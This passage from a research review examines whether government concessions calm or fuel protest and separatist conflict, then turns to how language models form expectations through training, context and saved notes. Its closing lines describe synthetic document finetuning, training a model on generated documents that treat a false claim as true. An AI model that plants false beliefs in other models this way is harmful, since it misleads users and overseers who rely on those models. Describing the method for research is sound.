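Leuschner and Hellmeier attribute this to protesters' fears that the authorities might bring the bill back. They note that the security law introduced in 2020 again allowed the extradition of Hong Kong residents to mainland China.

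The sequence fits other explanations equally well. By September, protesters had four other demands, so they had reasons to continue even if they were certain the bill would not return. If they had mainly been motivated by fear of its return, protest should have dropped noticeably when the government replaced the suspension with a withdrawal. That comparison is imperfect because the other demands had spread between the two announcements.

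The security law is weak evidence too. It shows that the government in Beijing could reverse the concession, but not that people kept protesting because they expected this. Continuing to protest did not protect them, and Beijing may even have imposed the law because the protests had continued, in which case holding out contributed to the outcome the protesters feared. Leuschner and Hellmeier suggest that authoritarian governments also use concessions to gain time to target leading activists.

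The demand for elections is particularly hard to classify. Protesters could want elections for their own sake, or because elected leaders would be less likely to break other promises. In the second case, the commitment problem would have helped produce the larger list of demands, so the two explanations for continued protest would partly overlap.

Kishishita, Lin and Tung (2022), in *Preferences for Government Concessions Amid Protests and Repression*, designed a survey experiment that could separate these motives. They surveyed 1,400 people in Hong Kong in May 2020 and another 1,400 in June, showing them different packages of concessions that combined political reform with changes to economic policy, policing, relations with the mainland and government personnel. They hypothesized that people would be more willing to accept a policy concession if it came with wider voting rights, because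 only a change in who holds power would make the promise credible.

The experiment can test this because it varies housing reform and elections independently, which shows whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that housing reform alone makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept a package, and elections alone make them 8 points more likely. If the two together add 13 points, people may simply want both. If they add 20, the extra 7 suggest that elections make the promise of housing reform more believable.

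The design has limits as a guide to protest. The respondents came from an online panel chosen to match the population by age, gender and education, not from a sample of protesters. They also chose between packages, and someone may prefer one package to another without being willing to stop protesting in return for either.

Hong Kong can help explain what might keep a protest going, but it can't show how often concessions fail. People remember the case because the protests continued. If they had ended when the government suspended the extradition bill, few people outside Hong Kong would know about the bill or cite it as evidence on concessions.

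### Retreats that the government later reverses

*Buying Time*, a 2025 preprint, argues that concessions often succeed even when protesters expect the government to withdraw them, which would be surprising if distrust kept people in the streets. It examines Jordan and Egypt, where subsidy cuts threatened to cause unrest. A government facing protest could suspend the cuts and reintroduce them after the crowds had gone.

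The preprint calls this a temporary concession. It argues that governments use temporary concessions when repression would harm them or outsiders constrain its use, and when ignoring the protest could make it grow. Using the two cases and a nationally representative survey experiment, it finds that temporary concessions defuse unrest even when people doubt they will last.

The explanation starts from the same difficulty that Leuschner and Hellmeier describe but reaches the opposite conclusion. A retreat interrupts the protest's momentum, and each person then has to decide whether to keep protesting when others may be leaving. Each individual does better to go home, even if the group would do better to stay. In the numerical example above, the movement might gain 1 by holding out, but a member who leaves avoids their share of the burden and hardly affects the result.

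In de Vogel and Sun's model, a broken promise works because moderates value the promise for its own sake, so the tactic should become less effective as they lose trust in the ruler. If the problem is mainly coordination, the tactic could keep working on people who trust nobody. A researcher could test this by comparing a country's first temporary concession with its third or fourth, after people had seen the government reverse the earlier ones.

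The case evidence for temporary concessions is biased because the preprint counts a concession as temporary only if the government later reintroduces the policy. Suppose ten governments cancel a price rise and secretly plan to restore it. Six restore it without trouble, and four never do because the protests continue. Only the first six count as temporary concessions, so the tactic appears to work every time. The survey experiment avoids this bias because the researcher decides what people are told, but it measures reactions to a description of a concession rather than behaviour in a crowd.

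A temporary concession also makes later protest harder to measure. If protesters go home when a government withdraws a price rise in March and return when it reinstates the rise in November, a study of the week after the concession would find that it worked, while a study of the following year might find that it only delayed the protest. Researchers would also have to decide whether to attribute the November protest to the concession or to its reversal.

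Most bargaining over protest is probably less dramatic than any of these cases. Persian-language reports on 2,789 socio-economic protests in Iran between 2012 and 2021 show extensive bargaining, and the protesters often gained concessions. In NAVCO 3, by contrast, direct concessions are rare. International news agencies are much more likely to report a march against a president than workers winning unpaid wages from a provincial office.

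The Iranian bargaining involved many separate government bodies. This may help officials keep protests small, since they can settle with one group at a time, but it also makes promises harder to keep. A local official who promises back pay may depend on a ministry in Tehran for the money. If the money doesn't arrive, the workers have a new grievance, and they may take it to a higher level of government.

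## Effects over months and years and on other groups

A concession can increase protest the next week but reduce it over the following year. Suppose a movement that wins nothing would hold two protests a week for 30 weeks and then give up. If the government concedes something, the movement holds four protests the next week, as people press for more, and then one a week for ten weeks. A study covering only the first week would find that the concession doubled protest, while one covering the whole year would find that it cut the total from 60 protests to 14.

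A longer period also gives other groups time to react. In the simple rule, a concession lowers what remains to be won (b) only for the people who receive it, but it can raise the expected chance of winning (p) for anyone who hears about it. It could therefore calm the group that receives it while encouraging others to protest. Studying those other groups is a good way to look for the learning effect, because they have received nothing that could satisfy them.

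### Latin American challengers a year later

In *Persistent Challengers* (2015), James Franklin examined challenges to Latin American governments and asked whether the same challenger acted again within twelve months. Challengers were more likely to act again if they included organised groups, had staged earlier challenges, wanted a change of regime, opposed an authoritarian government, or drew more people to their protests. Repression had no consistent direct effect on whether they did.

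The study also examined concessions, but Franklin does not list them among the factors consistently related to persistence. This is only weak evidence that concessions make no difference, because a challenger who joined even one more march counts as persistent. The measure would therefore not show the effect of a concession that cut the number of marches from fifty to one.

Like Ritter and Conrad, Franklin argues that repression filters out less committed groups. Suppose there are 50 committed groups and 50 less committed ones, and that after a first challenge to the government, 80% of the committed groups and 30% of the others would make another. If protest is safe, all 100 groups make a first challenge and 55 make another. If repression makes protest dangerous, only 40 of the committed groups and 10 of the others make a first challenge, and 35 of those 50 make another. Repression has raised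 the rate of persistence from 55% to 70% but reduced the number of persistent groups from 55 to 35.

The same filter could make concessions seem to fail in repressive countries, even if they worked equally well on each kind of group everywhere.

*Persistent Protesters, from Selma to Hong Kong* (Franklin, 2015) applies the argument to Hong Kong, where protesters had camped in the streets for two months in 2014 and faced tear gas. Franklin took this as a sign that they were committed enough that repression was unlikely to stop them. Mass protest returned in 2019, but that is well beyond the twelve months he had studied.

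Franklin's earlier study, *Contentious Challenges and Government Responses in Latin America* (2009), found that challengers won more concessions when they made limited demands, and that democracies conceded more often. People with limited demands and people in democracies are also less persistent, so selection could make concessions seem to reduce protest over a year more than they do. It may well bias the one-week estimate in the opposite direction.

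Governments also conceded more when they had recently faced criticism over human rights and were receiving a lot of foreign aid and investment. Such criticism would make a poor instrument, the outside influence on concessions that Leuschner and Hellmeier lacked. A donor's displeasure might make a government concede regardless of how much protest it expects, but criticism tends to follow repression and unrest, and it may encourage protesters directly.

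### Israeli conciliation and Palestinian attacks

Dugan and Chenoweth followed one conflict for 17 years. The outcome they measured was attacks, so their results can't show whether more or fewer Palestinians demonstrated.

Dugan and Chenoweth used a computer program to find Israeli government actions in 243,448 Reuters articles. About 30% of the program's entries contained errors, so research assistants checked them all by hand, which left 6,070 actions. Dugan and Chenoweth then compared the number of conciliatory and repressive acts in one month with the number of Palestinian attacks in the next, controlling for attacks in the previous four months. The data cover 1,208 attacks between June 1987 and December 2004. They exclude 1993 because the company that first collected the attack records lost the ones for that year.

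Repression was never followed by significantly fewer attacks, and in the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, it was followed by more. The results for conciliation are harder to read. Over the whole period, x conciliatory acts in a month change the logarithm of expected attacks in the next month by

0.048x − 0.003x²

This curve peaks at eight conciliatory acts in a month and doesn't return to the level of attacks expected after a month with none until 16. Dugan and Chenoweth conclude that attacks rose after months with eight or fewer acts and dropped after months with more, but the curve implies more attacks after a month with nine to 15 acts than after a month with none.

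Applying the same arithmetic to their results for each period gives a less favourable picture of conciliation than their summary does.

| Period | Average conciliatory acts a month | Attacks peak at | Attacks fall below the zero-act level after | Attacks at the average, compared with zero acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 7.6 | 8 acts | 16 acts | 21% more |
| First Intifada (1987–93) | 4.0 | 7 acts | 15 acts | 2.3 times as many |
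| Oslo years (1993–2000) | 10.2 | 12 acts | 25 acts | 2.8 times as many |
| Second Intifada (2000–04) | 8.1 | No peak | The first act | 35% fewer |

These numbers are rough because they come from rounded coefficients. The comparison with zero acts is especially unreliable for the Oslo years, when only about two of the 76 months had no conciliatory act. But in two of the three periods, the results show only that a great deal of conciliation went with fewer attacks than a moderate amount did, not that the usual amount reduced attacks. The Second Intifada provides much better support for the idea that conciliation reduces attacks, since each conciliatory act in that period went with about 5% fewer attacks the next month. It was also the period of the suicide bombing campaigns, when many people would have expected conciliation to be useless.

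Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a handful of gestures made Palestinians doubt Israel's sincerity and encouraged armed groups to push for more, while a steady run of gestures was believable. That would fit the commitment problem. Alternatively, a government may make a few gestures when it expects trouble and many when negotiations are already going well. Controlling for past attacks would not remove that difference in circumstances.

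They also separated acts that benefited Palestinians in general, such as announcing a troop withdrawal, from acts that benefited known militants, such as releasing prisoners. During the First Intifada, attacks rose after small numbers of concessions to militants but not after concessions to the wider population. In the Second Intifada, only concessions to the population had a statistically significant calming effect. But the two estimates for that period are close (−0.055 and −0.041), and the one for militants is much less precise because Israel made so few concessions to them, so the result doesn't show that conciliating militants had no effect.

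We can't tell what conciliation would do by itself, even from the results for the Second Intifada, because Israel carried out at least one repressive act in every month of the data.

### Concessions to divided movements

Palestinian politics in these years was split among several organisations, some of which rejected any settlement. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, studied how such splits affect self-determination movements, which seek autonomy or independence for an ethnic group. Divided movements won concessions much more often than unitary ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to win one. But concessions to unitary movements did more to settle the dispute.

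In a divided movement, a government can satisfy one faction, such as the moderates, while others keep fighting. Cunningham concludes that states use concessions as bargaining tools as well as to end disputes. If so, continued conflict doesn't necessarily mean a concession failed, because the government may have wanted only to weaken its opponents or find out which faction would make a deal.

Cunningham's book *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* adds that more divided groups are more likely both to be accommodated and to fight a civil war. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, she argues that divided movements are harder to bargain with because division makes promises less believable and each side less sure of what the other wants. Division would then cause both the concessions and the wars, so a researcher who ignored it would find that concessions tend to come before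 wars even if the concessions had no effect.

### Refusing one group to deter the next

A government with several restless regions also has to think about the groups it isn't bargaining with. Suppose the government loses 10 if it grants autonomy to one region and 40 if it fights a war to prevent it. If there are no other regions, it should concede. Now suppose there are ten others, and each has a 50% chance of demanding and getting autonomy after a concession but only a 10% chance after a war.

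Loss from conceding = 10 + (10 × 0.5 × 10) = 60

Loss from fighting = 40 + (10 × 0.1 × 10) = 50

The government is now better off fighting, even though the war is four times as bad as the concession it prevents. With five other regions, the total harm would be 35 if it conceded and 45 if it fought, so it should concede.

This is the reputation argument, which political scientists borrowed from the economics of firms that start price wars to keep competitors out. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) tested it on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had more ethnic groups, and if the land that might be disputed later was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), Walter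 argues that ethnic groups decide whether to challenge a government partly based on whether it has conceded before.

In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter later added laboratory experiments with undergraduates and histories of Indonesia and the Philippines. She argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh both to keep those territories and to show its other minorities that secession would be painful.

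The argument combines two claims, one about governments and one about the groups watching them, and either could be true without the other. For example, a government might fear imitators when there are none.

#### Do governments behave this way?

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, present the strongest evidence against the claim about governments. They identified 464 self-determination movements between 1945 and 2012, more than twice as many as earlier lists, which had missed many nonviolent movements in rich democracies. They coded government responses in detail for a random sample of 106 movements.

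Of the 51 movements in both this sample and Walter's data, Walter records no accommodation for 59%, while Sambanis and his co-authors found at least some for all but 4%. Walter records none for the Nagas and Tripuris, although India gave each group its own state, or for the Eritreans, who won independence.

Some of the gap comes from a broader definition of a concession. For instance, Sambanis and his co-authors count the San Andrés Accords, although Mexico largely failed to honour them. They therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter definition, which counted only major changes that were almost fully implemented. Even then, only 16% of cases had no accommodation.

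The corrections remove Walter's main result. A negative coefficient here means that governments with more ethnic groups concede less.

| Data | Movements | Coefficient for number of ethnic groups (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's original data | 86 | −0.10 (0.05) |
| Same movements, with corrected responses | 86 | −0.04 (0.04) |
| Same movements, strict definition | 86 | −0.01 (0.04) |
| New random sample | 101 | 0.02 (0.03) |
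| New random sample, strict definition | 101 | 0.08 (0.03) |

The second and third rows are particularly damaging because the result disappeared even though Sambanis and colleagues could replace Walter's coding for only 35 of the 86 movements. Walter's finding also depends on India, the most diverse country in the data, which accounts for almost a tenth of the cases. Without India, the coefficient is half as large and no longer significant.

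They don't claim to have refuted the reputation argument altogether. The number of ethnic groups in a country is a crude measure of how many might imitate a successful challenger. For example, independence for Puerto Rico would not obviously set a precedent for Texas, which, unlike Puerto Rico, is a full state. A government might also worry about its reputation only with groups as strong as its current challenger. But these are new versions of the argument, and Walter's data do not support them either.

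#### Do other groups follow?

Sambanis and his co-authors did not test whether a concession encourages other groups. *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (Forsberg 2013) tested this with data on territorial concessions around the world from 1989 to 2004, and found no evidence that they set off new separatist conflicts, either in the same country or in others.

The corrected data give little reason to think that governments behave as Walter described, refusing concessions whenever they would invite many imitators. A defender of the reputation argument would need this to be true to argue that the concessions governments do make are the harmless ones.

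Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, argue that both sides are partly right. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013, and asked whether a group was more likely to start a war over territory after seeing another group win autonomy or a share of central government. They assumed that the influence of such a concession halves every three years.

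The effect on other groups depended on whether the concession had followed fighting. When a government granted autonomy after an armed conflict, the odds that another group would start a war were at first about 3.6 times as high. The risk was concentrated among groups with neither autonomy nor a place in central government. Their yearly probability of starting a war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points, then returned almost to normal within ten years. Power-sharing after a war had a similar but slightly smaller effect on groups excluded from government. Groups already in government did not react.

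Most of the effect of autonomy came before 1990, which may be why Forsberg, who looked at later years, did not find it.

In India, groups seem to have copied the methods that won concessions as well as the demands. In the 1950s, Nehru's government conceded new states to language movements only if they rejected violence. Similar demands spread, but organised armed conflict did not. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the northeast. In 1989, a Bodo rebel leader said the government negotiated only with groups that showed force, and named three that had won agreements that way.

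The evidence that peaceful concessions are safe is weaker than the evidence that concessions after a war are dangerous. For autonomy granted without prior fighting, the coefficient is −0.315 with a standard error of 0.804, which is compatible with anything from an 85% fall in the odds of another war to odds 3.5 times as high. The upper figure is nearly the estimate for concessions after fighting. Bormann and Savun also measured only new wars, so their analysis would show no effect if a peaceful concession led five other groups to march peacefully.

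Another problem is that the war before a concession may itself have made other groups more likely to rebel, by spreading weapons or weakening the army. Bormann and Savun's control for other conflicts covers only the previous year. However, these effects can't easily explain their finding that further wars were especially likely when the government had defeated the rebels and then granted autonomy anyway, while there were none when the rebels had won and received autonomy. A victorious government does not look weak, so other groups may have learned that it rewards rebellion even when the rebellion fails.

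In the earlier worked example, a concession encouraged people by revealing weakness. But a strong government can also raise p by showing that it is willing to give something to those who fight.

### Autonomy and new institutions

Timing also seems to matter for the group that receives autonomy. Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015) argue that sceptics have overstated the case against autonomy, partly because much earlier research looked at selected cases. They found that autonomy helps to prevent conflict where there has been none, but that after a conflict, autonomy alone may not be enough to prevent another.

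Bormann and Savun's data seem to contradict this, because groups that already had autonomy were more likely than others to start a war over territory. They suggest that regional governments may give a group the organisation it needs to rebel, or that states may grant autonomy to the groups they already consider most dangerous. If states do the latter, simply comparing groups with and without autonomy would make autonomy look worse than it is. This bias would probably be greater after a war, when the government knows which groups will fight, so it could also explain some of the difference between early and late autonomy.

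Still, the results of both studies support conceding before anyone takes up arms. Granting autonomy early seems more likely to keep the peace with the group that gets it, and it does not lead other groups to think that fighting wins concessions.

Woo and Conrad find that new democratic institutions lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of mass mobilisation. This makes sense if the two threats come from different people. A legislature gives ambitious members of the elite seats and influence, which is a reason to stay loyal. It may also give the opposition a legal party with offices and members. Rivera Celestino (2025), in *Parties of dissent*, argues that opposition parties help people in dictatorships to coordinate and communicate, which makes mass dissent possible.

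The protection against coups is also limited. *Dictators beware!*, an analysis in The Loop, found that legislatures and ruling parties reduced coups that only reshuffle the leadership, which made up less than 38% of attempts, but had a negligible effect on coups that change the regime. A ruler who creates a parliament may therefore be safer from colleagues who want the top job, but not from officers who want a different system, and may also face larger protests.

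### Sorting the results

Much of the apparent disagreement about the effects of concessions disappears when the results are sorted by how long researchers tracked events, what they counted and whose behaviour they measured.

| Study | Time span | Outcome | Who reacts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuschner and Hellmeier | One week | Protest events | Protesters in the same place | More protest |
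| Dugan and Chenoweth | One month | Attacks | Palestinian armed groups | Fewer in the Second Intifada, mixed before |
| Franklin | Twelve months | Any new challenge | The same challenger | No consistent effect reported |
| Cunningham | Years | Settlement of the dispute | The same movement | Better results with unitary movements |
| Cederman and colleagues | Years | Armed conflict | The group given autonomy | Less conflict if there was none before |
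| Woo and Conrad | Years | Coups and mass mobilisation | Elites and the public | Fewer coups, more mobilisation |
| Walter | Years | New separatist challenges | Other ethnic groups | Fewer after a refusal |
| Forsberg | Years | New separatist conflicts | Other ethnic groups | No effect |
| Bormann and Savun | Up to ten years | New wars over territory | Other ethnic groups | More if the concession followed fighting |

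Most of the long-term evidence concerns armed or separatist conflict, while the best short-term estimate concerns protest. None of these studies shows whether a concession to peaceful demonstrators leads other peaceful groups to protest over the following year. For example, a study of ethnic wars is little help in predicting whether teachers will strike after a city government gives striking bus drivers a pay rise.

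## Experiments on how individuals react to concessions

Governments choose which protests to concede to, so researchers studying real protests have to guess how those protests would have gone without the concession. Survey experiments remove this selection problem through random assignment. Participants read a short account of a protest, and a randomly chosen group gets a version that includes a concession. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything except what they read, including traits that event datasets don't record, such as stubbornness.

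*When social movements fail or succeed* shows how much it can matter whether researchers assign people to take part in collective action or only observe who joins. In one of its two experiments, 169 people dealt with a mock environmental organisation, and the researchers chose which of them would take part in its activities. People who had joined collective action in the past were generally more willing to join in future, but that may only mean that some people like joining things. Those assigned to take part were less willing than the others, and a liking for joining can't explain this difference because the researchers chose who took part.

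Survey experiments, such as Hummel's in Kyrgyzstan, record only what people say they would do. Their answers may show whether a concession makes them more or less willing to protest, but not how many would turn up.

### News of a concession to somebody else

*The Power of Protest Messages* (Shao 2019) tests whether news of a protest in one Chinese city makes people elsewhere more willing to march. It starts from a remark made in October 2012, when people in the port of Ningbo protested against the expansion of a petrochemical plant. One protester said that Xiamen and Dalian had already opposed such projects and that Ningbo would lose face if it didn't. The protest in Xiamen had led the local government to move its plant further away.

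The experiment used a real protest against a copper and molybdenum plant in Shifang, Sichuan. Of the 2,452 Chinese internet users in the analysis, 319 read an entertainment story and the rest read about Shifang. The Shifang story had sixteen versions, assigned at random, which differed in whether they mentioned violence by the protesters, arrests, tear gas, or the city's announcement that it would stop building the plant. Everyone then imagined that their own city was planning such a plant and rated, on a four-point scale, how willing they would be to demonstrate against it.

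| What people read | Change in willingness, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| The city cancelled the plant | 3.3% higher |
| Protesters were violent | 2.0% lower (significant only at the 10% level) |
| There was a protest | 1.3% higher (not significant) |
| Police made arrests or used tear gas | Close to zero |

The concession raised responses by about 0.13 of a point on average, equivalent to 13 people in 100 moving up one step, for instance from "not likely" to "likely". That is small, but if everyone in a city of a million adults read the news, and one in a hundred of those who moved up a step actually marched, the crowd would grow by 1,300.

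This is unusually direct evidence for the learning effect. The respondents had won nothing, so the concession couldn't satisfy them, but reading about it made them more likely to believe that protest could change a government's decision. Because respondents were randomly assigned to read about the concession, selection can't explain either result.

Shao recognises that people exaggerate their willingness to protest, but argues that this doesn't matter as long as the news item doesn't affect how much they exaggerate. It might in China, where someone who has just read that a Party secretary gave in to a crowd may feel safer telling a survey that they would join a protest. But news of 27 arrests didn't make people more cautious, as it should have if fear were shaping the answers that strongly.

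It is surprising that news of repression had no effect. Those who read it thought protesters were more likely to be detained, so they had taken it in. In the simple rule, that should raise c and keep some of them at home. Perhaps one more report of arrests was too little to change anyone's plans, or it frightened some people and angered others.

The sixteen versions could also help with the problem of mixed policies, because some people read about a concession alone and others read about a concession with arrests or tear gas. But Shao's main model adds the separate effects together, so it doesn't test whether the combination has an effect beyond their sum.

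People who trusted the government reacted more to its actions, while people who distrusted it reacted more to the protesters' actions. A concession should surprise distrustful people most, so they should have learned the most from it if surprise were all that mattered. They may not have learned more because they didn't believe the announcement.

Shao also compared news articles with social media posts and found that state-controlled outlets were more likely to show officials responding to protesters' complaints. A government that advertises its concessions to look benevolent may therefore encourage more protests. Censorship limits this effect by keeping many protests out of the news.

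### When people's own side wins

A concession to people's own movement can satisfy them as well as encourage them. The other experiment in *When social movements fail or succeed* led 368 people to see the Chilean student movement as either a success or a failure. Those who saw a success had more faith in what the group could achieve, but those who saw a failure became more willing to take part in future.

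The Chilean and Chinese results are consistent if the simple rule is right. In both countries, success raised people's belief that protest works. In China, people still had everything to win, so they became more willing to protest, while in Chile they may have had less left to fight for. But the studies differ in many other ways, and most government offers are less clear-cut than "success" or "failure".

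In *Emotional Protester Perspective*, Onursal proposed an online survey experiment in Argentina and the United States on how protesters react to a wider range of government responses. Onursal predicted that partial and full accommodation would both bring joy, but that joy would lead people to keep protesting only after partial accommodation. Full accommodation would reduce protest by removing the reason for it.

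Onursal planned to test these ideas with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a concession into a part that works through something else, such as an emotion, and a part that doesn't. If the emotion is anger, for example:

Indirect effect = (effect of the concession on anger) × (effect of anger on willingness)

Total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

Suppose a partial concession lowers anger by one point, and each point of anger makes people 0.4 points more willing to protest. The indirect effect is −0.4. If people who are equally angry are 0.3 points more willing to protest after a concession than without one, the direct effect is +0.3 and the total effect is −0.1. The direct effect is the part that didn't pass through the feelings the researchers measured, so it could still work through a belief that the government is weak.

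A concession can therefore encourage and discourage protest at the same time. If the direct effect were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the total effect would be a small rise instead of a small fall. So even if concessions make people less angry, protest could still increase the next week, as Leuschner and Hellmeier found.

A government deciding whether to offer half of what protesters want needs to know the total effect of that offer. This is the difference in average willingness to protest between people who read about a partial concession and people who read about none.

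Reduced anger is different from the satisfaction effect, and the simple rule does not include emotion. If anger matters separately, a government could calm people by showing them respect while giving them very little, or it could grant a demand so grudgingly that they stayed furious.

Joy is also different from the learning effect, which works through p, an estimate of the chance of winning. People can decide that the government is likely to give way again without feeling any joy, and the learning effect would then appear as part of the direct effect. Shao asked about this belief and found that it rose.

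#### Why the split is less reliable than the total

Researchers can randomly assign the stories people read, but not the emotions they feel. People who already dislike the government may be both angrier and more willing to protest, whatever they read. The effect of anger on willingness to protest would then seem larger than it is.

This mistake would distort the direct effect too. In the example, the total effect was −0.1 and the indirect effect was −0.4, which left +0.3 for the direct effect. If each point of anger actually added only 0.1 to willingness, the indirect effect would be −0.1 and the direct effect would be zero. The concession would have seemed to encourage protest only because the analysis overestimated its calming effect. Random assignment protects the estimate of the total effect from this mistake, but not its division into direct and indirect effects.

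Shao's mediation analysis has the same problem. It attributes 55% of the link between the concession and willingness to protest to people's belief that protest works, against 6% for grievances and almost nothing for trust. But the survey asked about willingness and effectiveness in random order, so some people said whether they would protest before they said whether protest works, and they may have adjusted the second answer to justify the first. The statistical model also fits the data badly, scoring 0.21 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.9. It's reasonable to conclude that the concession raised both belief and willingness, but not that 55% is a good estimate of how much one caused the other.

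Onursal planned a sensitivity analysis, which checks how strong hidden differences between people would have to be to change the conclusion. An experiment could also try to change the emotion along with the concession, for example by having a minister grant the same demand with an apology in one version and a sneer in another.

### Does ignoring protesters anger or discourage them?

The effect of a concession also depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Often it would have done nothing, and researchers disagree about how protesters react to inaction.

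*The Politics of Ignoring* (Bishara 2015) argues that being ignored can make people angry and indignant enough to keep protesting. The evidence comes from workers' protests in Egypt in the last years of Mubarak's rule. Ignoring includes refusing to communicate with protesters, physically avoiding them and making condescending statements about them. It also depends on how protesters see an official's behaviour. For example, a minister who quietly studies a demand for a week will seem to be ignoring the workers if they hear nothing.

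The opposing view is that people learn protest is useless when the government stays silent. In the earlier worked example, a person who saw the government refuse to concede lowered their estimate of the chance of winning from 0.155 to 0.106. This view predicts that people who reason this way will stop protesting.

A third possibility is that protesters who expected a beating may be relieved when the police leave them alone, and more willing to return because protest now looks safer. The same inaction could therefore insult strikers waiting for a minister to meet them and encourage dissidents who had feared arrest. Franklin's term for inaction is "toleration," one of four categories used to classify government responses to 827 challenges in seven Latin American countries. The others are concession, repression, and the two combined.

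The Egyptian workers' case is good evidence that being ignored can provoke people, but not that it usually does, because workers who gave up after a week of silence are less likely to attract a researcher's attention than workers who escalated. The Chilean experiment gives some support to Bishara's view, since people became more willing to act after a failure even though they had less faith in the group than after a success. But a movement can also fail because the government openly refuses its demands, which is different from ignoring the movement.

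Like Bishara, Onursal expects that being ignored makes protesters angry and keeps them protesting. An experiment could test this by comparing people who read that the government ignored a protest with people who read only about the protest. If the first group were angrier and more willing to march, Bishara and Onursal would be right, at least about imagined protests.

How people react to being ignored affects how to read the event data, because the government ignored many of the protests that won nothing. If being ignored discourages protesters, concessions would seem by comparison to prolong protest, and if it angers them, concessions would seem to calm it.

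Bishara adds that when a government ignores protesters, this may affect how they respond to what it does next. Workers who have spent a month outside a ministry without an answer may treat a pay offer as overdue, or as proof that only persistence gets attention. An experiment that describes a single government response can't detect this effect. It would need to vary how long the protesters had waited before the offer.

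### Swedish voters after a government backs down

People who don't protest can still react to a concession at the next election. Gren and Leuschner (2024), in *Outcome Isn't Everything*, studied this using Swedish election results from 2002 to 2018. Their study measures what people did rather than what they said they would do, although it isn't an experiment.

Local governments in Sweden sometimes propose closing a school to save money, and residents often respond with protests and petitions. Gren and Leuschner followed 599 such proposals, of which 382 ended in closure. For each proposal, they compared support for the party leading the local government in two places: the school's voting district, which typically has about 1,300 voters, and the rest of the municipality. They then measured how the gap between the two changed after the proposal.

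The party lost 1.1 percentage points in the district when it decided to close the school, and 0.8 points when it withdrew the proposal. Gren and Leuschner conclude that voters punish the intention even if the party doesn't carry it out. A party that has tried to close a school once may try again, and residents who had to campaign to stop it won't want to repeat the effort. This resembles the commitment problem, except that the school did stay open.

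The loss of 0.8 points is relative to never having proposed the closure, so it doesn't show whether a party that has already proposed it does better by withdrawing than by going ahead. The estimates put the benefit of withdrawing at about 0.3 points, but the standard errors imply a range from roughly 0.7 points worse to 1.3 points better, so withdrawal could have saved the party all of its losses or none of them.

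Selection also affects this comparison, because local governments decide which proposals to withdraw. If they back down where residents are angriest, they might have lost far more than 1.1 points by closing those schools. The study treats a school that stayed open as a withdrawn proposal, so some residents may never have heard a clear announcement that their school was safe and may not have known they had won anything.

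Support may already have been slipping before the proposals. Compared with the last election before the proposal, the party's advantage in the district was 0.3 points higher one election earlier and 0.6 points higher before that. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the results barely change when Gren and Leuschner allow each district its own trend, so the earlier decline probably explains only a small part of the loss.

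Gren and Leuschner call the effect substantial because less than 1.1 points separated the two main political blocs in about 5% of Swedish municipalities in 2018. But they measured the loss in one district, and an average municipality has about twenty. If the districts are of equal size, losing 1.1 points in one of them lowers the party's overall vote share by about 0.06 points. The proposal may also have lost the party votes in the other districts, but their method subtracts any change that all districts share.

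School closures are unpopular with almost everyone, so giving in to protests against them is safer than giving in on a divisive issue. *When Should Governments Listen to Social Protests?* (Brummel and Toshkov, 2024) reports a survey experiment in the Netherlands that varied whether a majority supported a reform that protesters opposed. People were more willing to let the government ignore the protest when the majority supported the reform, and also when they supported it themselves. Giving in to protests against a popular reform may therefore calm the protesters but anger the reform's supporters, some of whom may start protesting too.

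## How AI systems form expectations about concessions

Protesters form expectations about a government from how it has treated them and people like them. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can expect a concession from someone it has never dealt with, because developers train it on large amounts of text about strikes, negotiations and uprisings. It can also form new expectations while it works. Researchers have studied both ways of forming expectations, though mostly for reasons unrelated to concessions.

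### Training, context and saved notes

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In post-training, they give it examples of good answers and reward it for responses that score well. A model might learn from news reports that governments often break promises, or learn during reward training that asking a second time gets results.

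Context is the text available to a model as it works, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. If the other side makes a concession early in a negotiation, the model can use it until the conversation ends, but its parameters stay the same.

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, may also save notes. At the start of a later session, software loads some of these notes into the model's context. Notes affect the model only while they are in its context.

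In the earlier worked example, a concession raised people's belief that the government was weak from 0.3 to 0.72. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 because of its training and reasons in the same way. After a concession, it would finish the conversation at 0.72 but start the next one at 0.3, unless it had saved a note. If the developer trained the next version on records of the conversation, every copy of that version might start above 0.3, including copies that work for people who never conceded anything.

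Released models generally don't learn from the people who use them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, companies collect feedback, then train, test and release a new version. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that a system may collect logs and documents after release but often performs no better on day 500 than on day one. It says continual learning, in which a model would keep learning after release, is arriving piece by piece. Products differ in what they save, so a claim about what AI agents remember needs to name the product.

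How a model's memory is designed matters as much as whether it has one. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) used a 30-round game in which the model saw only the ten most recent rounds, so by round 14 it could no longer see a betrayal from round 3. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) instead let older events fade but kept major betrayals permanently in view. A broken promise might therefore affect how the same model treats the other side for only ten rounds under the first design, but indefinitely under the second.

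### Documents that change what a model believes

Researchers can test the effect of training text through synthetic document finetuning. They generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat a claim as true, then train an existing model on them. They usually pick a false claim because the model is unlikely to have learned it anywhere else.

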